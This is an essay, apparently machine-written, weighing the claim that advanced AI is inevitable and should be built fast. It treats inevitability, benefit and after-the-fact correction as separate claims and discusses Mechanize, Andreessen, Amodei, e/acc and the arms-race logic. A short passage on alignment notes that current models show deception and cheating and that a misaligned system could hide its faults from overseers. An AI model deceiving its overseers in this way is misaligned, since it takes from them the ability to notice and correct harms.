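# The view that advanced AI is inevitable and should be accepted, and the objection that it neglects safety

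## Three claims that are often made together

Many technologists, investors and government officials believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is coming whatever anyone decides, and that this is good news. They think people should accept it, build it quickly and repair any damage along the way. Critics answer that building advanced AI is a choice, that this view ignores the people who would be harmed, and that some damage can't be repaired. The dispute is much older than computers, and each side is less united than it looks from outside.

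Most people first meet the argument in a practical form, at work or at school. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) collected several versions. Advocates tell companies that they will fall behind without AI, teachers that students who cannot use it will struggle to find jobs, and governments that China and Russia are already investing in AI weapons. They compare anyone who objects to the hand weavers who resisted the mechanical loom in the early nineteenth century. Eisikovits thinks this reasoning is misleading in general but concedes that the military version has force. The versions also concern two decisions that have to be settled separately, whether to adopt AI (as when a firm considers buying a product) and whether to develop it further (as when a government considers letting anyone build a more powerful system).

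Set out in full, the argument about development runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI is possible. Nothing in nature reserves intelligence for brains.
2. The rewards for building it are very large, in money, in military strength and in knowledge.
3. If one company or country holds back, a rival will build it instead.
4. The knowledge spreads. Researchers publish, change jobs and reach the same results independently, so nobody can lock the technology away.
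5. So someone will build advanced AI.
6. Advanced AI will do more good than harm, and delay costs lives that it would have saved.
7. People can correct the harms that do occur once the systems are in use.
8. So the right course is to accept advanced AI, build it fast and fix problems as they come.

The argument moves from a forecast in the fifth line to advice in the eighth. It needs the claims about benefit and repair in between, which speakers tend to leave out in casual conversation.

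The claims also depend heavily on what "advanced" means. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. It already exists, so the disputed forecasts are about what comes after it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Fisher and Severini (2025) adopt that definition in *Making AI Inevitable* but admit that it is not very precise. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A person can reasonably be certain that AI assistants will improve but unsure whether superintelligence will ever be built, so an argument that moves from the first to the second without further support is missing a premise.

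The argument depends mostly on the premise about rivals. That premise implies only that a builder achieves nothing by stopping alone, and it leaves open what would happen if the main builders stopped or slowed down together.

### Why the claims come apart

The argument rests on three claims. The *inevitability claim* is that someone will build advanced AI whatever any person, company or government decides. The *benefit claim* is that AI does so much good that faster development is better and people die when it is delayed. The *correction claim* is that people can best find and fix AI's harms after the systems are released.

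None of the three claims follows from the others. An epidemic can be unstoppable and still be bad, and a vaccine can be well worth hurrying but never get funded. A drug may save many lives and also have a side effect that no doctor can reverse. A trivial phone game may have faults that an update quickly fixes, but that doesn't make its release urgent. Each claim can be true or false regardless of the other two, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, proof that no government could stop AI would not show whether its makers could repair the damage it caused.

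"Inevitable" can mean that someone will eventually build the technology, that it will arrive by about a certain date, or that it will take a certain form, such as machines that replace workers instead of helping them. Each of these claims needs separate support. A forecast for the century leaves much about the next five years undecided, and most of what a legislature or a company board can affect will happen in those years.

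People hold these claims in different combinations. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation of work is both inevitable and desirable. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to bring it about. The investor Marc Andreessen is popular with supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement begun online in 2022 that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. But *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is "open, not predetermined". Andreessen is a techno-optimist, meaning he believes that technology is the main source of human progress and that its good effects will outweigh its bad ones, but he does not claim there that the outcome is fixed.

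Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes nearly the opposite position. In January 2026 he described humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, welcomes rapid technical progress but wants protective technologies to come first. Drago's *Technocalvinism* defends a similar position, called differential technological development, against Mechanize. This approach would speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive.

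| Holder | Inevitability claim | Benefit claim | Correction claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Accept it, but allow that delay may be possible | Accept it | Do not argue it |
| Andreessen | Rejects a fixed future | Accepts it | Accepts it: more technology solves the problems that technology causes |
| Amodei | Accepts that holding back alone would not stop AI | Expects huge benefits, but denies that faster is better | Rejects it: safety work must keep up with capabilities |
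| Buterin | Holds that people can steer the direction | Accepts it for protective technology | Prefers to build defences first |

Amodei's position is the hardest to classify as optimistic or pessimistic. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade, but he still calls it reckless to build the technology too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that the risks of building AI are fixed, and holds that they depend on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems. If that is right, a society that could not stop AI from being built would still have a good deal to decide about how to build it.

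The precautionary principle, a traditional objection to the correction claim, holds that society may guard against serious or irreversible harm before anyone has proven it. Andreessen lists the principle among the "enemies" of progress and calls it deeply immoral. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof, that is, whether a plausible threat of grave harm is enough to justify restraint or developers should go ahead until harm appears.

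With AI, the dispute also involves alignment, which means making a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Unlike a faulty bridge, a misaligned AI system could conceal its faults. Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023 because that year's models were incapable of significant deception or cheating, but he wants time now because current models give researchers plenty of such failures to study. The correction claim depends on people noticing a harm while they can still act on it, which is less certain when a system can deceive its overseers.

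Even if the claims are independent, many people hold them together, partly for practical reasons. Dotson (2015), writing about science, technology and democracy, extended the criticism of technological inevitability to *permissionless innovation*, the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with problems if they appear. Belief in inevitability supports this policy, since a public that believes it cannot refuse a technology has little use for a procedure for seeking its permission. Financial interest may also help explain why the claims are held together. Eisikovits points out that companies that depend on the adoption of AI gain when the public sees it as both inevitable and necessary. That is a good reason to check their arguments, though it does not make the arguments wrong.

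### The older debate about technology and choice

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill gives a society its feudal lord and the steam-mill its industrial capitalist. The economist Robert Heilbroner revived the question in 1967 with a restricted answer, that technology drives history most strongly when markets have freed technical change and the institutions that might guide it are still weak. UMSL's *Technological Determinism*, lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, summarizes the more pessimistic view of the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, that technology need not be unstoppable but is becoming so because people have abdicated responsibility for it. Langdon Winner,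 in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), used the term "technological drift" to describe how people may control each invention while nobody controls innovation as a whole, and its unplanned consequences accumulate as everyone adapts. Ellul and Winner were both criticizing this loss of control, so it would be odd to cite them in support of the view that people should relax and enjoy it.

By 2015, "technological determinism" was mostly a term critics used to dismiss claims without examining them. That year, the political scientist Allan Dafoe separated the claims grouped under the label so that scholars could judge each one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites that work in distinguishing a strong form, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change, from a weaker one, in which society also shapes technology but technical momentum matters more.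 Dafoe also suggested that determinist accounts are more accurate over long periods and across many societies, because military and economic competition puts societies that decline a powerful technology at a disadvantage. Within one country or one decade, politics, culture and accident have more influence. Much of the confusion about AI comes from applying a claim of inevitability at the large scale to next year's decisions.

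Fisher and Severini trace the determinism in AI forecasts back to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration", and later predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological *singularity*, a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, was inevitable, and thought the exact technical route unimportant. Ten years later he added a social reason: so much would be at stake that people would stop at nothing to get there first. This is much the same as the premise about rivals in the argument above. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later called the singularity humanity's "destiny".

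The writer Kelly (2010) reached a similar conclusion from the history of invention. Different people often invent the same thing at the same time, so Kelly reasoned that if history ran again, it would produce a very similar sequence of inventions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead argued that radical transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible, and that nobody can guarantee either in advance. Fisher and Severini call Vinge's and Kurzweil's version "strong" and Bostrom's "weak". They add that, for both versions, belief in a coming transformation gives companies and states a reason to race for the first-mover's advantage, which brings the transformation nearer. Some of the evidence for inevitability therefore reflects how many powerful people believe in it.

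### Two families of critics

The critics fall into two main groups. The first fears that people will lose control of very capable AI systems, or that someone will use them to kill on a large scale. Its best-known document is the statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published in May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, was among those who signed it. Many of these critics accept much of the forecast. They expect AGI, perhaps soon, and that is why they are afraid.

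The other family is about who loses, who gains and who decides. Its writers focus on distributional harm, meaning loss that falls on particular groups even when society as a whole gains, and they tend to regard talk of inevitability as a way to keep those groups out of the decision. Eisikovits, for example, observes that the great powers could use AI weapons in conflicts in countries too poor to take part in the arms race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. Karpf argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation can change which direction that is.

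The two families do not form a united opposition. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, prominent critics whose work Fisher and Severini discuss, trace techno-optimism and the transhumanism it supports, the project of using technology to surpass human limits, to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. Their criticism also applies to some of the pessimists, because much of the early writing on AI catastrophe came from a milieu that included transhumanism.

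Jedlička raises a different objection, to scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence as AI takes over economic, cultural and political functions. Jedlička argues that these scenarios are themselves determinist, because they depict a society sliding toward disaster without serious resistance, when conflict and organised opposition would be likely to change its path. The objection is fair, because a scenario that leaves out how people might respond is a poor forecast, but such a scenario may still be useful as a warning.

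They also disagree about remedies. Many who fear catastrophe had asked for a slower pace, so they had reason to be pleased when Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public, and objected to letting the industry police itself.

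## The case that advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, have made the fullest recent case for the inevitability claim. They argue that companies have no real choice between building AI agents that take over entire jobs and building AI tools that help people do those jobs. Agents will be so much more useful, they say, that if one company holds back, another will build them. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but can't keep it from reaching the valley floor.

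They apply this to far more than AI. In their view, physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilization, at least approximately. People will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever they choose now.

For AI, it again matters whether "inevitable" means that the technology will come some day, soon or in a particular form. Barnett and his co-founders assert that advanced AI will come some day and that it will replace workers. They are more careful about "soon", since they allow that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology they cannot forgo. The evidence that advanced AI will come some day is much better than the evidence that it will come soon or in a particular form.

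### How one invention leads to the next

The argument begins with the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before people had learned to grind lenses, or electric lighting before they could generate electricity. This network of prerequisites is usually called the "tech tree", a term familiar from strategy games. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a project to draw the whole network for the major inventions in history, including an unexpected connection between the revolver and the movie camera. Dependence by itself only rules out some sequences. Learning to grind lenses didn't guarantee that anyone would make a telescope.

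So the argument also needs the claim that inventions appear soon after they become possible. Barnett and colleagues support this with cases in which two people invented the same thing at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could smelt aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the mixture. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both went to the patent office with nearly identical telephone designs on 14 February 1876.

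In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) counts at least three other people who had made working telephones years before Bell and Gray applied for patents, so the world would probably have had telephones if neither man had lived. Kelly puts Gray's application three hours ahead of Bell's, whereas in the Mechanize essay Bell's was entered fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth, but the order hardly matters here.

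The essay's example from AI is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power for a model of that size first became available around 2020. This gap of about two years is their best evidence for "soon", because it suggests that AI companies do not leave new hardware unused for long. But Nvidia made more chips because customers were paying for them, so when a model becomes possible depends partly on how much people have decided to spend.

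### Many inventors, one invention

Scholars had long been collecting such coincidences. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, traced the idea of multiple discovery in sociology to the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who wrote about it in 1917, and to William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who listed about 150 cases in 1922. Merton also noted that people had been independently rediscovering the idea itself for centuries.

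Merton thought a discovery became "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough investigators were paying attention to the problem. People who cite multiple discovery as proof of inevitability tend to forget that attention is also required, though it is easier to change than the stock of knowledge and tools. Merton attributed attention partly to developments within a science and partly to social needs, and a society can change what it asks its scientists to work on.

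Merton had put the point more boldly in 1961, in a passage that the Mechanize essay quotes. As *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, he proposed that every discovery is in principle a multiple, and that the ones made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. This is hard to test because scientists often abandon a project when they hear that somebody else has finished it, so nobody can count how many others may have been working toward a discovery credited to one person. But Merton also thought that a scientific genius was worth a considerable number of less talented scientists, which means that the same discoveries would have taken longer without the genius.

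The surveys Kelly collects are more solid. In 1974 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether anyone had ever anticipated their work; 46 percent said once or twice, and another 16 percent said three times or more. A survey of 203 British high-energy physicists gave similar results. Kelly also cites Adam Jaffe's study of patent disputes. In 45 percent of cases, both parties could prove that they had working models within six months of each other, and in 70 percent, within a year. But two inventors seldom end up in a dispute over priority unless their inventions were close in time, so these figures can't show how often inventions in general are made independently at about the same time.

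The most informative evidence is statistical. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several catalogues into 1,546 cases of invention and counted how many had two independent inventors, how many had three, and so on up to six. The counts fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of doing something. If μ is the average number of people who make a given discovery in some period, the share of discoveries that exactly k people make is

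P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

Kelly takes the fit as a sign that who finds what is essentially random, and that inventors are therefore nearly interchangeable. But the formula also implies that some available discoveries go unmade in a given period, which is somewhat awkward for strong determinism. If μ is 1, about 26 percent of the available discoveries have two or more discoverers, 37 percent have one, and 37 percent have none. If conditions stay the same, 14 percent are still undiscovered after two such periods and 5 percent after three.

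A simple model like this shows how "some day" and "soon" can come apart. As long as the effort continues at a steady rate, the chance that a feasible discovery stays unmade shrinks toward zero. But if people put in half as much effort, μ halves and the average wait doubles. The same mathematics makes the eventual discovery nearly certain and its date adjustable. (Real research is less tidy, since one discovery changes the odds of the next.)

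Kelly's best example comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept nuclear scientists from copying one another. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart found that six separate teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, had each derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to work out what a nuclear chain reaction requires. If one team had missed it, the other five would still have had it. However, the teams wrote the formula differently, and four treated it as mere theory. Only two built it into their experiments, and one of those two went on to make a bomb.

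Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable, but not what each country did with it. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and their designs had different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly infers that somebody was going to produce an electric bulb, but that nobody could have predicted the design that reached the shops. He argues that an idea becomes less inevitable as it becomes more specific. This makes it harder to argue from multiple discovery that AI must take one particular form.

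These cases show that removing one inventor usually does little to stop a technology, but they don't show what would happen if someone removed a condition that all the inventors shared. The nuclear teams, for example, were independent, but they were all working on the same problem because of the same military incentive.

### Separate societies

Barnett and colleagues extend the argument to whole civilizations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and their ancestors had been out of contact with Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet Aztecs and Spaniards both had irrigated and terraced farming, street grids around central plazas, the number zero, dyed cotton cloth, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and those of octopuses and squid, which evolved separately but have much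 the same arrangement of lens, iris and retina. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies find it because it works.

Kelly tried to measure the convergence. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia, 22 of which also arose in the Americas. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region. The correlation was 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of the similarity is to be expected, since people need blades before they can make axes. But there is no obvious reason why pottery always came before metalwork, since a metalworker doesn't strictly need to know how to make pots.

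These numbers are striking, but they compare the order of steps and leave out the dates. Two societies can take the same steps thousands of years apart and still score close to 1. The Spaniards arrived in Mexico with steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, none of which the Aztecs had, and that gap mattered far more to the Aztecs than the shared sequence.

In *No True Scotland*, Maas argues that the way people choose which societies to compare can make their reasoning circular. Many of us recognize a civilization by its stone monuments, roads and standing army. If societies are included because they have these things, it is circular to conclude that civilizations converge on them. Maas would also count societies that took other routes, such as Cahokia in North America, which had a complex hierarchy and dominated its region without a writing system. Barnett and colleagues include writing among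 the things on which civilizations converge. Cahokia does not refute them, because they claim only a rough convergence, but leaving out such cases will exaggerate how similarly civilizations develop.

### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) states the long-run version of the claim more exactly, as the Technological Completion Conjecture. According to this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. A technology is "possible" here if physical laws and material constraints allow it.

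Proponents argue that a society may underfund a line of research for decades, but progress in other fields keeps making that research easier. Eventually, either someone reaches the capability by an indirect route, or instruments and understanding improve so much that a tiny effort is enough. On this view, short-term priorities affect when people get a capability but not whether they do.

Bostrom says the conjecture could fail in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however much work people put in. Or people might continue doing science in general but never develop a particular technology that they could have developed. A reader could also accept the conjecture but deny its condition, that technological development continues, because a catastrophe or a permanent halt might end it.

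Even if the conjecture is true, the consequences of these capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive, on laws and institutions, and on chance. Nobody has to use a capability just because it exists. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to guess, although everyone knows where the journey will end five hours later. If machines can match human intelligence, the conjecture is a fairly good reason to expect that they eventually will, but it doesn't support the claim that this will happen soon or that AI will replace workers.

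In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy draws on innovation research to reach a compatible conclusion. He expects the major technological paradigms to turn up eventually in one way or another, but thinks people can have a large effect on their timing, sequence and details. Existing technologies can be combined in an enormous number of ways, inventors explore these combinations haphazardly, and a technology that gets an early lead, often by accident, tends to attract the money and talent that keep it ahead. But the useful combinations may be few, and there are many routes to the same regularities in nature, which would make the same discoveries more likely. Clancy and the founders of Mechanize both expect the major technologies to arrive. They disagree about whether history would repeat itself in roughly the same order and the same way, and Clancy's position on that is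 better supported.

### Rivals

The inevitability claim relies on competition to explain why people could not agree to leave a dangerous technology alone. Allan Dafoe uses the term "military–economic adaptationism" for the pressure that competition puts on societies that decline a powerful technology. Over time, the societies that survive are those that adopted the technology and those that copied them. Like natural selection, this process acts on whatever variation exists, and nobody needs to want the outcome.

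The mechanism is strongest when the advantage is large and comes quickly. Barnett and colleagues accept that limit and use it to exclude human cloning, which would take decades or centuries to make a country more competitive. They expect AI to meet both conditions easily, reasoning that if machines can in principle do any task, a nation that refuses AI will soon fall far behind the rest.

Among companies, the clearest record of this reasoning is an email that Sam Altman, then the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and his answer was "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology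 for the world and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. The project would also support all regulation, he said. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court record of *Musk v. Altman*.

OpenAI began that year, but the fear of a rival persisted. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing Musk "extreme mental stress", according to an email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. He worried that its co-founder Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they had the same worry about him, because the structure he wanted for OpenAI could give him absolute control of AGI (Internal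 Tech Emails prints this message too). By November 2024 Musk had his own AI company, xAI, which is a plaintiff alongside him in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024).

The emails partly support the premise about rivals, since Google would hardly have stopped if Altman had. They also show people joining a race because they believed nobody could prevent it, which is the feedback Fisher and Severini describe. Two companies founded partly or wholly in response to a competitor are now in the race too.

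Competition between countries is a harder problem than competition between firms. Congress could in principle restrain all American companies at once, but it could not restrain a laboratory in China, and no government has authority over both countries. This is why the argument often shifts from companies to nations when someone proposes regulation. In its published reply to Musk, OpenAI called it "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI".

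A simple example from game theory shows the assumptions behind the national version of the argument. Two governments each rank four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| This government's choice | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |

Here each government does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they say that the race with China makes advanced AI inevitable.

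But the ranking is an assumption. If both governments came to believe that the winner would probably lose control of what it had built, they might prefer shared restraint to victory, and the 4 and the 3 would change places. Each would then want to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A suspicious government would still build, so the danger of a race would remain, but reliable inspection could end it. How strongly rivalry pushes countries to build therefore depends on how dangerous they think advanced AI is and whether they can check what their rivals are doing.

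### How soon, and in what form

Competition is also the main reason to expect advanced AI soon, since rivals spend more and wait less. But competition can't supply missing knowledge. Merton studied the search for a way to find longitude at sea, which was among the most pressing practical problems of the seventeenth century. *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains that, despite the urgency, astronomers could not use the moon's motion to solve the problem until they had Newton's theory, and even then they had to wait for better measurements and mathematics.

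Those who give dates usually extrapolate from trends as well. In 2021 Altman wrote of "Moore's Law for everything", extending the exponential improvement of computer chips to technology as a whole, and called the resulting future "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a similar argument in *The Coming Wave* (2023), adding demand, falling costs and the incentives of company leaders. Fisher and Severini object that neither a past curve nor a theory about curves amounts to a law of history. Their example is a failed forecast by a sceptic, Theodore Modis, who argues that growth of this kind always levels off. In the early 2000s he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent. A trend can be good evidence about the next few years, and AI's recent progress gives forecasters plenty to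 work with, but whether AI arrives soon still depends on what people continue to fund and permit.

Barnett and colleagues argue separately about the form AI will take, and think it will assist workers only while its abilities are limited and will replace them afterwards. They compare giving a human cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm with building a robot that does the whole job. However good the tools are, every room still needs a person, but a manufacturer can make a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

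This is a good argument about what firms will want to buy once robots are capable and cheap, but a weaker one about what must happen. Whether a robot costs less than a worker depends on wages and the price of machines, but also on taxes, who pays when a robot causes damage, and whether the law requires a human to be present. Customers may also prefer a person for some kinds of work. Competition selects whatever is most profitable under the existing rules, and governments write many of those rules. Multiple discovery doesn't establish inevitability either, because it is weakest as evidence about the specific form an invention takes.

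Drago rejects the determinism altogether. Keller, a blogger who replied to the essay in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts much of it. Keller thinks that how a society produces its goods predicts a great deal about it, and that even the choice of crop matters, since rice requires shared irrigation while a family can grow wheat alone. But Keller points out that plenty of the world's water is not in the ocean, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Keller also argues that the route matters even when the outcome is fixed. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and India reached independence in very different ways, and hundreds of thousands of people died in India.

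Keller also objects to the essay's short closing section, which turns from what will happen to whether it will be good. Barnett and his co-founders argue at length that full automation is coming, but Keller finds that they support the claim that people should welcome it with only a paragraph and a half of attractive possibilities, without evidence or argument. Keller's own determinism gives a reason not to welcome full automation. If economic conditions shape how governments behave, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well.

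## The case that faster AI is better for humanity

Keller complained that the founders of Mechanize gave almost no reasons to look forward to the future they predicted. Marc Andreessen gave many in two 2023 essays, which remain the best-known statement of the claim that faster AI is better for humanity. He did not try to weigh the benefits against the chance of a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have since done so, and their results support his position under some assumptions and contradict it under others.

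### Growth, intelligence and cures

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) responds to fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen dismissed the first fear, arguing that people own and control AI, which is a machine, and that robots deciding to murder humanity belong in films. He expected AI to tutor children, assist professionals and speed up work in medicine, the arts and climate. NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site, reported that he considered developing AI a moral obligation.

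In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), Andreessen accepts the last of the five fears, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. But he argues that a ban is hopeless because AI is "math and code" that is already available, not a scarce material like plutonium. He thus answers the one danger he takes seriously with a version of the inevitability claim. Even if he is right that nobody can contain AI, the danger should still count when weighing its benefits and harms.

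*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October of that year, gives the economic argument. Andreessen names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going indefinitely. Better technology raises productivity, which lowers prices and raises wages, and he thinks everything good follows from that. (He adds that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create.)

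AI has a special place in this argument because it would speed up other inventions. A cancer drug, a safer car and a cheaper power station all depend on somebody working out how to make them, and AI would supply the intelligence to do that. Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver". He wants cheap intelligence and cheap energy to reinforce each other until the planet can support 50 billion people or more. He thinks AI can fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He therefore concludes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that preventing the AI that would have saved those people is "a form of murder".

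The historical part of this argument is strong. Global life expectancy was a little over 30 years in 1900 and is about 73 now, and technology and the wealth it produced account for much of the increase. The accusation of murder is weaker. If people are responsible for deaths they could have prevented by building a system sooner, they are at least as responsible for deaths they cause by building it carelessly.

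The precautionary principle is one of several enemies Andreessen lists, all of which he insists are ideas, not people. He describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology under names including existential risk, sustainability, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* objected that he was fighting a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in general. Treating risk management as an enemy also creates a more practical problem. Drug companies use it to find out whether a new medicine saves more patients than it kills, and nobody could check Andreessen's own claim about AI without something like it.

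The manifesto also praises adventure, conquest and "the romance of technology", and its "patron saints" include Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who became an early supporter of fascism. A reader may share these tastes, but they give no reason to think that faster AI saves lives.

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, still promotes the argument. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation in which the two men answer listeners' questions about the essay. In August 2025 the firm also helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on elections and on opposing strict AI regulation.

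### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen's list of patron saints opens with two pseudonymous accounts, BasedBeffJezos and bayeslord, whose owners helped found effective accelerationism (e/acc). *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that the first belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then started a chip company, Extropic. The movement's name is a dig at effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto* described e/acc as an obscure online ideology that the manifesto brought to a wider public.

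Its founders, Verdon and bayeslord, appeal to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. A living thing maintains its order by taking in usable energy and giving off heat. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that, under some conditions, matter driven by an outside energy source tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Verdon and bayeslord extended the idea to whole civilizations. On their account, life, markets and intelligence are successive ways of capturing energy, and the universe favours larger and smarter civilizations that capture more of it. They concluded that people should go along with this tendency and speed it up. They also wrote that they had no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

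Critics reply that a physical tendency cannot show what is good. The objection goes back to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that facts alone cannot establish what people ought to do. A forest fire and a hydrogen bomb both dissipate a great deal of energy. A person who prefers a thriving city to a fire needs some further reason, such as that people live good lives in the city, and it is that reason which justifies the preference. The tendency also gives no reason to prefer a future with people in it to one in which machines have replaced them and use more power.

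The best defence of effective accelerationism (e/acc) treats the physics as a constraint, since a society that stops growing may lose out to its rivals. This repeats the argument from competition, and it shows at most that a society needs enough growth to survive, not that it should grow as fast as possible.

The movement's other main idea comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism and technology as a single runaway process that humans do not control and may not survive. Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but draws the opposite conclusion, writing that the machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. That is reasonable to believe about ordinary machines. But the alignment problem is whether AI more capable than its makers will work for us, and Andreessen assumes that it will.

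Verdon has since put more effort into hardware. In October 2025 Extropic presented chips that compute with random electrical noise. It reported that, in simulations, the chips generated simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than conventional processors.

### What a year of delay costs

The claim that delay kills is at least partly a matter of arithmetic. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would end all those deaths, and a year's delay in building it would put off the cure by a year, then the delay would cost 62 million lives. A more general version is

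lives lost = deaths per year × share that AI would prevent × years by which the delay holds up the treatments

Suppose AI would prevent one death in ten, and a year's delay in building it would set treatments back by only six months, because trials and manufacturing would take up the rest of the time anyway. The delay would then lead to about 3 million deaths, which is a twentieth of the headline figure but still a terrible loss.

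The 62 million figure depends on AI helping to treat ageing, because most people die of age-related diseases, and better drugs for single diseases would leave most of them to die of something else a few years later. It also depends on inventions reaching people promptly. Tuberculosis has been curable for decades but still kills more than a million people a year, because the drugs and clinics don't reach them. The figure also gives every death equal weight, although a child saved from malaria gains many more years of life than an 85-year-old saved from pneumonia.

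The harm from a delay also depends on which AI is delayed. A limit on the largest general-purpose models would not necessarily delay a specialized system that predicts the shapes of proteins or reads X-rays. Andreessen does not make this distinction when he writes of "any deceleration of AI". An advocate of speed could answer that only general systems will produce the largest advances in medicine. That may be true, but the estimate of lives lost would then depend on the systems that critics consider the most dangerous.

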